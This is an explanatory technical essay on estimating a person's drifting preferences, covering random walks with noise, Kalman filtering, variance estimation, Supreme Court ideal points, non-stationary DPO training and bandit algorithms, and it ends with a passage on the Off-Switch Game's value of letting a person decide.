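The latest answer gets a weight of 0.28, the one before it 0.20, then 0.15 and 0.10. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing, and they used it as a rule of thumb before John Muth showed in 1960 that it is the right method for a random walk observed with noise. Partly for this reason, Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, calls the random walk with noise a "profoundly important model".

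An answer from Ana loses half its weight in about two months. Shephard measures an observation's useful life by the time its weight takes to fall to a tenth of the original, which for Ana is seven months. If σ² were 1 instead of 4, the gain would be 0.15 and the half-life about four months. The observer doesn't need a separate rule for when an answer is out of date, because σ² and the noise variance determine how fast it loses weight. Both have to be estimated from data.

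Old answers do seem to become less useful in practice. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues trained models on participants' choices and found that the models' errors increased within two weeks for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. This supports giving old answers less weight, but it doesn't show that the weights should fall exponentially, which would depend on the preferences following a random walk.

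Using old answers also makes the estimate slow to respond when the preference changes. *PREFER* (2026), a paper on review summaries tailored to each reader, simulated a reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of the reviews to another. Both of the methods it tested lagged behind the change.

### What a plain average gets wrong

An observer who believes that Ana's preference is fixed might average her last 36 monthly answers. The noise in that average has a variance of 36/36 = 1, so the observer would report a typical error of 1 point.

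But Ana has been changing all along. Her most recent step is missing from 35 of the 36 answers, the step before it from 34, and so on. The average therefore leaves out 35/36 of the latest step, 34/36 of the one before, and smaller and smaller shares of the earlier ones. The variance from these missing pieces is

σ² × (35² + 34² + … + 1²)/36² = 46

Adding 1 for the noise gives 47, so the actual typical error is about 6.9 points. The observer would have done better to use only the last of the 36 answers.

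The problem is worse if the observer acts on the stated error. If the average is +5 and the observer thinks the error is 1, they will calculate a chance of less than one in a million that Ana now prefers convenience, when the actual chance is about 23%.

A moving window, which averages only the last n answers, is a simple repair. The same reasoning gives its error variance:

R/n + σ²(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

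The first term is noise, which falls as the window lengthens, and the second is movement in the preference, which grows by roughly σ²/3 with each extra month. Their total is smallest when n is about √(3R/σ²). For Ana, that is √27, or about 5 months.

| Estimate of Ana's present score | Error if her preference were fixed | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answer only | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of last 5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
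| Average of last 12 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Average of last 36 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Exponential smoothing, gain 0.28 | – | 3.2 |

The best window is nearly as good as the filter, so most of the benefit comes from discounting old answers at about the right rate, and the exact shape of the weights matters less. *LATTE* (2026), which predicts how a user's taste will develop so that a language model can write to suit it, proves a similar result for preferences that move in a straight line. A plain average can be a better estimate than the latest observation when the movement is small compared with the noise, but it becomes outdated as the movement continues.

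### When the answers are choices

Ana's answers so far have been numbers, but people more often choose between two options. Suppose she picks one of two messaging apps, and that someone with a score of c would find them equally attractive. She picks the more private app if her score plus noise is above c, which has probability

Φ((θ − c)/√R)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit model, the same one that Thurstone's inner scale leads to and that Martin and Quinn use for votes. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which has nearly the same S shape.

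The first step of the filter is unchanged, and the variance still grows by σ² a month. But a choice reveals only which side of c Ana's noisy impression fell on. After the observer takes it into account, the distribution of her possible scores is no longer exactly normal. A common remedy is to replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. If she picks the private app, the estimate rises by

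(V/S) × φ(z)/Φ(z), with S = √(V + R) and z = (estimate − c)/S

where φ is the normal density. For the other app, swap the signs.

The observer's estimate of Ana's score is +5, with variance V = 14.2. If the apps are evenly matched for someone with that score (c = +5), either choice moves the estimate by 1.6 points and reduces the variance to 11.6. A numerical answer would have reduced it to 10.2, so the choice is about 64% as informative. If the private app is a much better deal (c = −5), picking it raises the estimate by only 0.3 points, since the observer expected it. Picking the other app would lower the estimate by 3.7 points. Unlike with numerical answers, how much the observer learns depends on which app Ana picks.

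Sports ratings use the same mathematics, with two players in place of two apps. Szczecinski and Tihon show that three rating systems, Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, are all simplified Kalman filters. Elo, the simplest, moves a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the result and its predicted probability. The constant takes the place of the variance, so it makes sense to reduce it once a player has played many games.

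Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, note that the distribution of the hidden quantity can usually be calculated exactly only if everything is linear and normal, or if the quantity has a modest number of possible values. Probit choices are an exception. Fasano, Rebaudo and colleagues (2019), in *A Closed-Form Filter for Binary Time Series*, proved that the exact distribution after each choice belongs to a known family, the unified skew-normals, lopsided relatives of the normal distribution.

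Martin and Quinn instead used a program that draws a value for the hidden number behind each vote, treats these values as numerical answers, and runs the Kalman filter forward through a justice's career. It then works backwards, drawing a position for each term, and repeats the cycle 200,000 times with new values. This took more than six days on a computer of the time, compared with 11 hours for a model with fixed positions.

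The backward pass uses later votes to refine estimates of earlier positions. Statisticians call this smoothing (unrelated to exponential smoothing). It would also improve estimates of Ana's past scores. In the middle of a long record of monthly numerical answers, the typical error falls from 3.2 points to 2.4. It can't improve the estimate of her score today, because there are no later answers yet.

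### Forgetting in the training of language models

Developers who train language models on people's choices also have to decide what to do with old data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. It gives a three-year-old choice the same weight as yesterday's, because each pair, whatever its age, adds −log s(h) to the loss that training minimises. Here s is the logistic function, and h measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, compared with a reference model.

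Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced Non-Stationary DPO, which multiplies the loss for a pair collected at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the value used in several of the experiments, a pair loses half its weight every 13 or 14 time steps. If the data were Ana's numerical answers and the loss were squared error, the best estimate under these weights would be exactly exponential smoothing with a gain of 1 − γ. For choices between responses the match is only approximate. The method also produces no equivalent of P, so it gives a model fitted to recent preferences without saying how uncertain those preferences are.

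Son and colleagues don't assume a random walk. They assume only that the total distance the preferences travel, adding up every movement regardless of direction, is no more than a known budget B. The change could be a single jump, a steady slide or many small movements. Under this and some further assumptions about the data, they prove that the trained model's expected shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

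d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of preference parameters and n the number of pairs. With a fixed budget, the shortfall goes to zero as data accumulate.

A random walk has no fixed budget. Ana's score moves an average of 1.6 points a month, so over 100 months it travels about 160 points, even though it typically ends only 20 points from where it began. If B and n both grow in proportion to the length of the record, the bound gets larger as more data arrive. This guarantee is therefore no use for a random walk, though the method may still work on one. The Kalman filter's error floor shows that no method could bring the error to zero anyway.

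Son and colleagues also recommend a different discount, setting 1 − γ to √(B/(dT)). If Ana's typical step were a quarter as large, this would halve 1 − γ, while the Kalman gain would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Their rule therefore reduces forgetting by less than the Kalman filter does when preferences change more slowly. This is because the rule has to allow for movements that all go in the same direction, while the filter assumes that many of them cancel out.

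In the experiments, the researchers created the changes in preference themselves. The first experiment used artificial data in which the preference stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Non-Stationary DPO predicted more than 80% of later choices correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A moving window eventually did about as well as Non-Stationary DPO, but it needed more training and was more sensitive to the window's length.

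The other experiments fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions shift gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Non-Stationary DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary DPO around 55% |
| One automated judge of responses suddenly replaces another | Gap of up to 20 points when the change is large and recent |
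| The standard shifts gradually from helpfulness to safety | Gap of more than 10 points |
| No change | No difference |

Telling the model the date of each pair, without changing the weights, made no meaningful difference in the survey experiment.

These results show that forgetting helps when preferences have moved from one settled state to another. None of the simulated preferences followed a random walk. In the gradual changes, the last third of the record came from the new, settled preference, which makes recent data unusually reliable. For the shift from helpfulness to safety, the formula for γ also used the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know.

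### Changing the rate of forgetting

A constant gain assumes that Ana is equally changeable every month. Shephard replaces the random walk with a martingale whose step variance can change, and lets the noise variance change too. If Ana's σ² rose from 4 to 16 during an unsettled period, the appropriate gain would rise from 0.28 to 0.48. Since the observer can't see σ² directly, Shephard runs a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, each with a different guess about the variances, and keeps those that predict the data best. Shephard applies the method to US inflation, but it would also suit a person who is settled for years and then changes quickly.

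In more recent work on language models, *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) discounts earlier turns of a conversation exponentially, and does so faster when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one. Liao's reasoning is that "I love X" and "I don't love X" share most of their words, so a close resemblance often signals a correction. But "I still love X" resembles the original just as closely, and in that case the old statement deserves more trust. Liao acknowledges that similarity is an imperfect proxy. The method also exempts the developer's standing instructions from discounting, so that a long conversation doesn't weaken safety rules.

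*PEARL* uses prediction errors to decide how much to forget, so that it can discard old data about users who have changed and keep it for those who haven't. In one simulation, 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then settled. PEARL tried more options during those rounds than a greedy method, which always picks whatever currently looks best. It overtook the greedy method in the fourth round and was 3.6 points ahead by the tenth.

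*HyperTrace* (2026) replaces the numerical score with weighted descriptions in words, such as "prefers concise implementation details". After each choice, a language model rates how well each description predicts what the user picked, and the weights change accordingly. These updates alone could give one description nearly all the weight, making the system slow to detect a later change. HyperTrace therefore also merges descriptions with the same meaning and replaces the duplicates with new ones about other aspects of the user's taste. This has much the same effect as adding σ² to Ana's variance every month, since it keeps the estimate uncertain enough for the next answer to change it.

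## Estimating the step variance

The filter's gain depends on the ratio of step variance to noise variance, and the calculations so far used known values for both of Ana's variances. A real observer has only her answers and must estimate from them how much of the variation is lasting change and how much is noise.

### How differences grow with the gap

Only lasting change makes two answers differ more as the gap between them grows. For answers k months apart,

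mean squared difference = 2 × noise variance + kσ²

Ana's mean squared difference is 76 at a gap of one month and 120 at a gap of twelve. Suppose the observer knows only these two averages. The extra 44 built up over eleven months, so σ² is 44/11 = 4. Subtracting one month's movement, 4, from 76 leaves 72, which is twice the noise variance, so the noise variance is 36. On a graph of mean squared difference against gap, σ² is the slope and twice the noise variance is the intercept.

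With answers at many different gaps, the observer can also check whether the points lie on a straight line. If they level off, Ana may have a set point, and if they curve upward, her preference may have a trend.

The method is simple but imprecise. A squared difference between two normally distributed answers has a standard deviation √2 times its mean, so a single pair of Ana's answers a year apart gives 120, plus or minus 170. Three years of monthly answers contain 24 such pairs, but they overlap heavily. For example, the January-to-January pair shares eleven months of steps with the February-to-February pair. The slope also comes from subtracting one uncertain average from another.

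The slope is even harder to see in choices. If the observer learned only which side of zero each of Ana's answers falls on, two answers given minutes apart would contradict each other 32% of the time, and this would rise only to 38% for answers given a year apart.

### Choosing the variances that predict best

The maximum likelihood method uses the whole record at once. The observer picks trial values for the two variances and runs the Kalman filter with them. Before each answer, the filter predicts what Ana will say, with a variance S = V + R. If e is the gap between the prediction and her actual answer, the trial values get a total score of

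log-likelihood = −½ × sum of [log(2πS) + e²/S]

The observer repeats this with other trial values and keeps the pair with the highest total. If the trial σ² is too low, the filter adjusts too slowly and S is too small, so e² is often much larger than S. If it is too high, the estimate follows the noise and S is larger than it needs to be, which lowers the total through the log term. Like the filter, the method also handles irregular gaps between observations.

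How long a record does this take? Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)*, derived the error for long records. With q again the ratio of step variance to noise variance, n the number of answers and s = √(q(q + 4)),

variance of the estimated q ≈ 2s³ / (n(q + 2 − s))

Ana's q is 0.11. After three years of monthly answers, the typical error in the estimate is also 0.11. Reducing the error to half of q would take about 140 months of answers, or nearly twelve years.

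### Why the estimate is often exactly zero

With short records, the estimate of σ² is often exactly zero, which would mean that Ana's preference never changes. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem. By chance, answers far apart in time can be closer together than neighbouring ones, which gives the graph of squared differences a negative slope. The likelihood can also peak at a negative variance, as the software company Estima notes in its manual page *Stock Watson JASA 1998*. Since a variance can't be negative, the search stops at zero.

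We can tell from the order of the answers when this will happen. Suppose we subtract the overall average from each answer and keep a running total of the differences. If the preference has moved, the high answers bunch together in one part of the record, so the running total moves far from zero before returning. Let L be the average of the squared running total, divided by the number of answers times their variance. When there is only noise, L averages about 1/6. Apart from rare cases in which the likelihood has two peaks, the estimate of σ² is above zero only if L is higher than that average.

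Suppose Ana answers 8, 8, 2, 2. Her average is 5, the running totals of her deviations from it are 3, 6, 3 and 0, and L is 0.28, so the estimated step variance is positive. If she gives the same answers in the order 8, 2, 8, 2, the running totals are 3, 0, 3 and 0, L is 0.09, and the estimate is zero.

With noise alone, L is usually a little below its average and occasionally far above it. Shephard puts the chance of a zero estimate at 66% for long records of pure noise. He recounts that Ansley and Newbold found thousands of simulated estimates very close to zero but argued that none was exactly zero, and that Cryer and Ledolter later proved that estimates could be exactly zero.

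The threshold of 1/6 applies if the observer averages over all possible values of Ana's starting score. If the observer instead fits the starting score along with the variances, L must exceed about 1/2, and estimates of zero become much more common. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, showed that this choice is crucial when the true variance is zero.

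*Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) calculates how often each version gives zero when the true variance is positive. The figures depend on the number of answers times the ratio of the typical step to the typical noise. For Ana, this product is a third of the number of months. The figures assume a large sample, so they are only rough for twelve answers.

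| Monthly answers | Chance of a zero estimate, starting score fitted | Chance of a zero estimate, starting score averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 40% |
| 24 | 42% | 19% |
| 36 | 24% | 9% |
| 60 | 7% | 2% |
| Long record, preference never changes | 96% | 66% |

An estimate of zero after one year is very weak evidence that Ana's preference is fixed, because even the better version of the method gives zero 66% of the time for people who never change and 40% of the time for people like Ana.

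An observer who accepts an estimated step variance of zero will give all of Ana's answers equal weight. In an example from economics, Stock and Watson modelled the trend growth rate of US output per person from 1947 to 1995 as a random walk. Maximum likelihood with a fitted starting level gave a step variance of zero, and so a constant trend of 1.8% a year. But growth had averaged 2.5% a year up to 1970 and 1.2% afterwards.

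### Better estimates from short records

Stock and Watson choose the step variance that would make the observed L the median result. To find it, they simulated the median of L for a range of step variances and tabulated the results. If Ana's first twelve answers give an L of 0.205, the typical step according to the table is one third the size of the typical noise, or 2 points if the noise is 6. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. It would still be zero for 28% of people like Ana after a year. After about thirty months, ordinary maximum likelihood that averages over the starting score would be more precise.

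For US growth, this method implied that the trend had fallen by about 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. Similar methods based on other statistics gave smaller changes, and one still gave zero. The method is also easy to misapply. Buncic (2021) found that it had been applied incorrectly in a well-known model of the natural rate of interest, which made the estimate of the step variance much too large.

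Another remedy is a prior, a probability distribution over σ² that the observer chooses before seeing any answers. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a range of plausible values, whose average is above zero even if the likelihood peaks at zero. But a year of noisy answers may do little to correct a bad prior, and some bad priors look neutral. A prior that makes every σ² from 0 to 100 equally likely gives a 96% chance that Ana's typical monthly step is more than 2 points. A prior that makes every typical step from 0 to 10 points equally likely gives an 80% chance.

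A prior for the monthly step is easier to judge by the yearly change it implies. Suppose the observer's prior for the typical monthly step is the right-hand half of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. There is then a 95% chance that the typical step is below 4 points, which would put the typical yearly change below 14. This seems reasonable for a questionnaire whose scale stops at 20, and it still allows for someone who hardly changes.

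The observer can also estimate σ² by pooling the answers of many people, even if each person answers only twice. Suppose 1,000 people like Ana answer twice, a month apart, and another 1,000 answer twice, a year apart. The slope between the two groups' mean squared differences gives an estimate of 4 for σ², with a typical error of 0.6. With 100 people in each group, the typical error is 1.8.

The pooled σ² is an average, and people may differ. If half of them never change and the other half have a σ² of 8, the average is 4, which implies a gain of 0.28. This is wrong for both halves. The gain should be close to 0 for the first half once they have given many answers, and 0.37 for the second. A common compromise is to start from the group's σ² and move towards each person's own estimate as their answers accumulate.

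Finally, the observer can ask the same question twice in one sitting. Ana's preference has no time to move, so the difference between the two answers measures the noise directly, as long as she doesn't remember her first answer. Even if the observer learned the noise variance exactly this way, estimating Ana's q would still take about 95 months instead of 140, because her preference takes time to move.

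Repeats can also mislead if some of the noise lasts all day. Suppose 16 of Ana's 36 units of noise variance come from her mood, which is the same throughout a sitting but different the next month. Two answers in one sitting have a mean squared difference of 40, compared with 76 for answers a month apart. An observer who attributed the whole increase to lasting change would estimate σ² as 36, nine times its true value. Mood adds the same 32 to the mean squared difference however far apart the sittings are, so the observer has to estimate σ² from how that difference grows as the gap increases from one month to two, six and twelve.

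### Supreme Court justices with a chosen variance

Martin and Quinn's study of the US Supreme Court has far more data per person than Ana's observer. It covers the votes of 29 justices in 3,450 non-unanimous cases from 1953 to 1999. Yet Martin and Quinn fixed the step variance in advance instead of estimating it. They set it to 0.1 per term for every justice except William Douglas, and described such values as their prior beliefs about how positions evolve. They used 0.001 for Douglas because his views were so extreme, and his cases late in his career so few, that his votes alone did not determine his position well.

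On a scale where the noise in each vote has variance 1, a step variance of 0.1 means a typical move of 0.32 per term, or 1.4 over twenty terms. When Martin and Quinn fitted a model with fixed positions, the conservative Anthony Kennedy and the more moderate David Souter were 1.1 apart, so under this prior a justice could cross that distance in a career. With the value for Douglas, the typical change over twenty terms is only 0.14.

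Harry Blackmun's shift was the most striking. Appointed by the Republican president Nixon, he began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. The estimated probability that he was further right in 1980 than in his first term was 0.00. The fixed model placed him almost exactly in the centre, at −0.04, with a typical error of 0.04. Like a plain average of Ana's answers, this estimate was precise, but it described a position he held only briefly as he moved from right to left.

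Not every justice moved like this. The probability that Potter Stewart was further right in 1979 than in 1958 was 0.14, which Martin and Quinn did not count as a clear change. John Harlan was almost certainly further right in 1964 than in 1954, but the probability that he was further right in 1970 than in 1954 was only 0.55, so he may have moved right and then back.

To check whether the choice of 0.1 created these movements, Martin and Quinn tried smaller values. At 0.01, several justices still showed clear trends, which is good evidence that they really moved relative to their colleagues, because this prior makes large changes unlikely. At values near 0.001, the positions became fairly flat, but a prior this tight would flatten almost any path, so this isn't evidence of stability. These tests don't establish which variance is right.

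The random walk model fit slightly better than the fixed model, classifying 76% of votes correctly compared with 74%. Always predicting a reversal would have been right in 63% of cases. Both models were fitted to the votes they were classifying, which favours the more flexible one.

A deeper problem with reading the scores as absolute positions is that the votes can't distinguish a Court that has moved to the right as a whole from one that has received different cases. The probability of a vote to reverse depends on α_k + β_k θ, so if every justice's θ rose by 1 in some term and each case's α_k fell by β_k, every probability would stay the same. The connection between one term's scale and the next comes mainly from the random walk, with its chosen variance, and the prior on the cases. Martin and Quinn also note that justices may vote strategically, in which case a score could change because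 a justice has new colleagues.

Political scientists still use the scores, and the Martin-Quinn Scores (2025) website added data for the 2024 term in December 2025. Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019) criticise the fixed variance in *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models*, arguing that standard dynamic models smooth out rapid changes. Their alternative allows for occasional large steps. In simulations, it did better than the standard model when the hidden quantity changed quickly and equally well when it didn't. On the Court's votes, it found shocks that the standard model had missed.

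In *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces*, Lei and Rodriguez (2023) estimated both the step variance and a parameter φ. φ is the fraction of the distance between a justice's position and a set point that remains from one term to the next. They used votes from 1937 to 2021 and assumed the same values of both parameters for all 48 justices. Their prior for φ was centred on 0.9, but their estimate after fitting the model to the votes was 0.976, close to the random walk's value of 1.

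Lei and Rodriguez also placed the justices on a circle instead of a line, so that the far left and the far right can vote together against the middle. On a line, a justice who often votes with the opposite extreme looks like a moderate. For most justices the two models gave similar paths, but Hugo Black, who drifts from left to centre in Martin and Quinn's model, hardly moves on the circle, and Douglas also looks much steadier. The circular model fitted the votes better in most terms. The comparison shows that an apparent change of preference can come from the voting model, but it doesn't show how much difference the fixed variance made, because Lei and Rodriguez changed both the geometry and the treatment of the variance.

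### Kidney patients over two weeks

By contrast, the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues followed many people for a short time. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed the three sessions needed for the analysis. Each session lasted about 22 minutes and had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependents. The six repeated comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

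This design could separate momentary noise from everything else by comparing changes of answer within a session with changes between sessions. But the main measure of stability combines both kinds of change. For each repeated comparison, it is the share of a person's answers that match their most common answer. Suppose one participant answers A, A in the first session and B, B in each of the next two, while another answers A, B, then B, A, then B, B. The first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems to be noisy, yet both get a stability of 67%. The reported 6–20% of changed answers therefore mixes noise and real change in unknown proportions.

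The agreement between models fitted to different sessions is more informative. Each model is fitted to only 60 answers, so two models would disagree somewhat even if the person's preference hadn't changed. But this estimation error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, so it can't explain why agreement fell slightly over longer gaps.

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

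| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 | 49 |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 | 153 |

The median split classifies about half the participants as unstable on each measure, however stable people are in general, so the count of 153 in the last cell is not an estimate of how many people really changed.

People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. People with unstable answers and stable models used many features throughout. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the total shift in feature weights rose strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74). But this total is a running sum of the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall, and noise alone would make it rise.

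The instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Noise in the answers would also make people harder to predict. A better sign of change is that errors grew over time in the group unstable on both measures, which was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

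Some of these participants probably changed how they chose, but the study can't show whether the change lasted. People who had never thought about allocating kidneys may have been forming a preference during the study, and fatigue or practice could also build up from session to session. Asking the same people again months later would help distinguish between these explanations.

The short period also makes slow change hard to detect. Participants who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average. In that time, the rate at which Ana contradicts herself would rise from 32.3% to 32.5%. Even with 404 people like her, each answering six repeated questions, the estimate of that rate would be accurate only to within about 1 percentage point. A study of this length could therefore fail to detect change in a preference that moves as fast as Ana's and has a 24% chance of reversing within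 a year.

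## When to ask the person again

Each month without an answer adds σ² to the variance of the observer's estimate of Ana's score. Asking her removes some of that uncertainty but takes up her time. The best schedule depends on how fast her preference changes, how much errors matter and how much time each question takes.

### The best interval

Suppose first that Ana's answers are exact. The observer asks her, relies on her answer for T months and then asks again. Each question adds c to the total loss. Errors add L per squared point per month, so being wrong by 2 points for a month adds 4L, and being wrong by 10 points adds 100L.

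We can derive the best T from the rule that variance grows in proportion to time. After t months the expected squared error is σ²t. Over T months this adds up to σ²T²/2, so the average monthly cost is

c/T + Lσ²T/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

T = √(2c/(Lσ²))

Let c = 50 and L = 1, so that asking a question is as bad as being wrong by about 7 points for a month. With σ² = 4, the best interval is 5 months. Questions and errors then each add 10 a month to the total loss. The best interval grows with the square root of c, so c has to quadruple before the observer should wait twice as long.

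Ana's real answers are noisy, so some error remains even just after she replies. Repeating the calculation with the Kalman filter's variance gives a best interval of just under 4 months and an average cost of 38 instead of 20. Keeping the 5-month interval would add only about 2% to that cost.

Firms face a similar problem with their prices. In *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2011), a firm pays to find out whether its price is still adequate and pays again if it changes the price, so it has to decide when a review is worthwhile.

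### Guessing the step variance wrongly

If the observer's guess at Ana's typical step is r times the true one, the interval will be too short by a factor of r (or too long, if r is below 1). The average cost is then (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. For exact answers this gives:

| Assumed typical monthly step (points) | Interval (months) | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never asks again | Grows without limit |
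| 0.5 | 20 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 (correct) | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 42.5 |

Guessing half or double the true typical step raises the cost by only a quarter. But a guess 1 point too low adds three times as much to the cost as a guess 1 point too high. The worst guess is zero, which maximum likelihood often gives for short records. An observer who accepts it never asks again, so no new answer can correct the mistake, and the average cost over ten years reaches 240 a month.

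For any fixed interval, the loss rises in proportion to σ², so an observer who is unsure of σ² should use the average of its plausible values. If Ana's σ² is equally likely to be 0, meaning her preferences never change, or 8, the average is 4 and the observer should start by asking every 5 months.

### Choosing among options whose values move

Often the observer only needs to know which of several options Ana likes best. An error in her score then matters only if it leads to the wrong choice.

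Suppose an assistant picks one of k privacy settings for a person every day. How much she would like each setting is a number between 0 and 1 that follows its own random walk, and the assistant learns only about the setting it picks. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem. Slivkins and Upfal measure performance by average regret per step, which is the value of the best option at each step minus the value of the chosen one, averaged over a long period. This standard is demanding because the best option changes over time. Comparing the assistant with a policy of always picking the same setting would be uninformative, because all the settings are equally good on average over a long enough period.

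In the easier version of the problem, the assistant sees the true value of whatever it picks. Slivkins and Upfal's method plays the current leader at least every other round. In the remaining rounds it rechecks any option that could have overtaken the leader since the assistant last saw it. Write σ now for the typical step of an option's value in one round. After τ rounds an unseen option has typically moved by σ√τ, so the method puts it in the queue for rechecking when

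leader's value − option's last seen value ≤ (safety factor) × σ√τ

Suppose σ is 0.01, the safety factor is 2 and the leader's value is 0.80. If an option's value was 0.70 when last seen, the assistant should recheck it after 25 rounds. If it was 0.60, the assistant can wait 100 rounds.

A fixed timetable does much worse than the rechecking rule. Suppose the assistant tries every option once, keeps the best for m rounds and then starts again. The trials add about k/m to the regret per round, and staleness adds about kσ²m, which is the same trade-off as in Ana's asking interval. The best m is about 1/σ, which gives a regret per round of order kσ. The rechecking rule reduces this to order kσ², apart from logarithmic factors, provided k is small compared with 1/√σ. Most of the improvement comes from not retrying options that are clearly behind.

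No method can have an average loss per round below order kσ². Suppose the two best options are within σ/4 of each other. By the next round, either one may lead by at least σ/4, and the probability of each outcome doesn't shrink as σ does. The assistant must choose before it sees which one leads, so it loses an amount of order σ on average. If the values of k options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two best are this close in a fraction of rounds of order kσ. Multiplying that fraction by the average loss in those rounds gives kσ².

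### When rewards are noisy

An assistant usually sees only a noisy sign of how much Ana likes a setting, such as whether she leaves it on that day. For this case, Slivkins and Upfal give a method with regret of order kσ, again up to logarithms. The method adds an allowance for noise and movement to each option's average reward, plays the option with the highest total, and restarts at regular intervals. Periodically restarting EXP3, a standard algorithm for rewards that can change in any way, has a weaker guarantee of order (kσ)^(2/3).

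That left a large gap between kσ, which a known method achieves, and kσ², which no method can beat. No later paper appears to have closed it. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (Chen, Golrezaei and Bouneffouf, 2022) proves a similar lower limit for values that are pulled back towards zero, and this limit approaches order kσ² as the pull becomes weak. But in that paper's model, the noise in a reward also becomes part of the option's next value, so seeing the reward reveals that value, which makes the problem closer to the easier version.

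A rough derivation suggests that kσ is the right answer. When a preference moves slowly, the variance of the Kalman filter's error settles near the typical step times the typical noise. (For Ana this gives 2 × 6 = 12, compared with the exact 10.2.) If the noise has a fixed size, the typical error is therefore proportional to √σ, which is much larger than σ. In a share of rounds of order k√σ, the two best options differ by less than this error, so any method will often pick the wrong one and lose reward of order √σ. The average loss per round is therefore of order kσ. The argument would hold even if the assistant saw a noisy reward from every option in every round, so a cleverer rechecking rule couldn't help. This sketch is not a proof, and like the rechecking result it assumes few options.

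Some changes in taste don't affect which option is best. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) bounds regret by how unpredictably the identity of the best option changes. In one of its examples, the values of two options swing widely together while the difference between them changes slowly, and the best option changes only five times in 1,000 rounds. In simulations, the regret of several algorithms depended on how fast the difference changed and hardly at all on the shared swings. If a bad week makes Ana like every setting less, the assistant has no new reason to recheck any of them.

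### Assuming only a limit on total change

All these results for random walks rely on the steps being unpredictable in direction. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, assume only a limit on total change, as Son and colleagues do. They add up the largest change in any option's value from each round to the next, and require that the total over T rounds is at most V. In the worst case, the best possible total regret is then of order

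(kV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Dividing by T gives (kV/T)^(1/3) per round. If V is fixed, having a thousand times as many rounds makes this ten times smaller. For a random walk, V is of order σT, so the guarantee stays at order (kσ)^(1/3) per round no matter how long the record gets.

The table compares the guarantees for five options and σ = 0.01. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only large differences mean anything.

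| What the assistant sees or assumes | Order of regret per round | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True values, rechecking when an option could have overtaken | kσ² | 0.0005 |
| True values, fixed timetable | kσ | 0.05 |
| Noisy rewards, best known method | kσ | 0.05 |
| Noisy rewards, restarted EXP3 | (kσ)^(2/3) | 0.14 |
| Noisy rewards, only total change limited | (kσ)^(1/3) | 0.37 |

Picking a setting at random would give a regret of 0.33, so the last guarantee is almost useless here. It is weak because it must hold even against an opponent who keeps the two best settings nearly tied and swaps them whenever the assistant has worked out which is ahead. Random walks rarely stay that close to a tie. But the guarantee still holds if Ana's tastes follow a trend or jump suddenly, while the others may fail.

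### Acting, stopping or letting Ana decide

So far the assistant has had to choose for Ana, but it could also leave the choice to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this by modelling when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Only the person knows U, the action's value to her, and being switched off has a value of zero. The machine's goal is to get her the best outcome.

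If the person is perfectly rational, the machine never loses by waiting, because she allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad, and both choices serve the machine's goal. Waiting is strictly better if U could be positive or negative.

How much better depends on the machine's uncertainty. Suppose its belief about U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. If the person decides, the expected outcome is the average of U with all negative values replaced by zero, which is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). If the machine decides alone, the best it can expect is m or zero, whichever is larger. The difference is the value of letting the person decide:

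sφ(m/s) − |m|Φ(−|m|/s)

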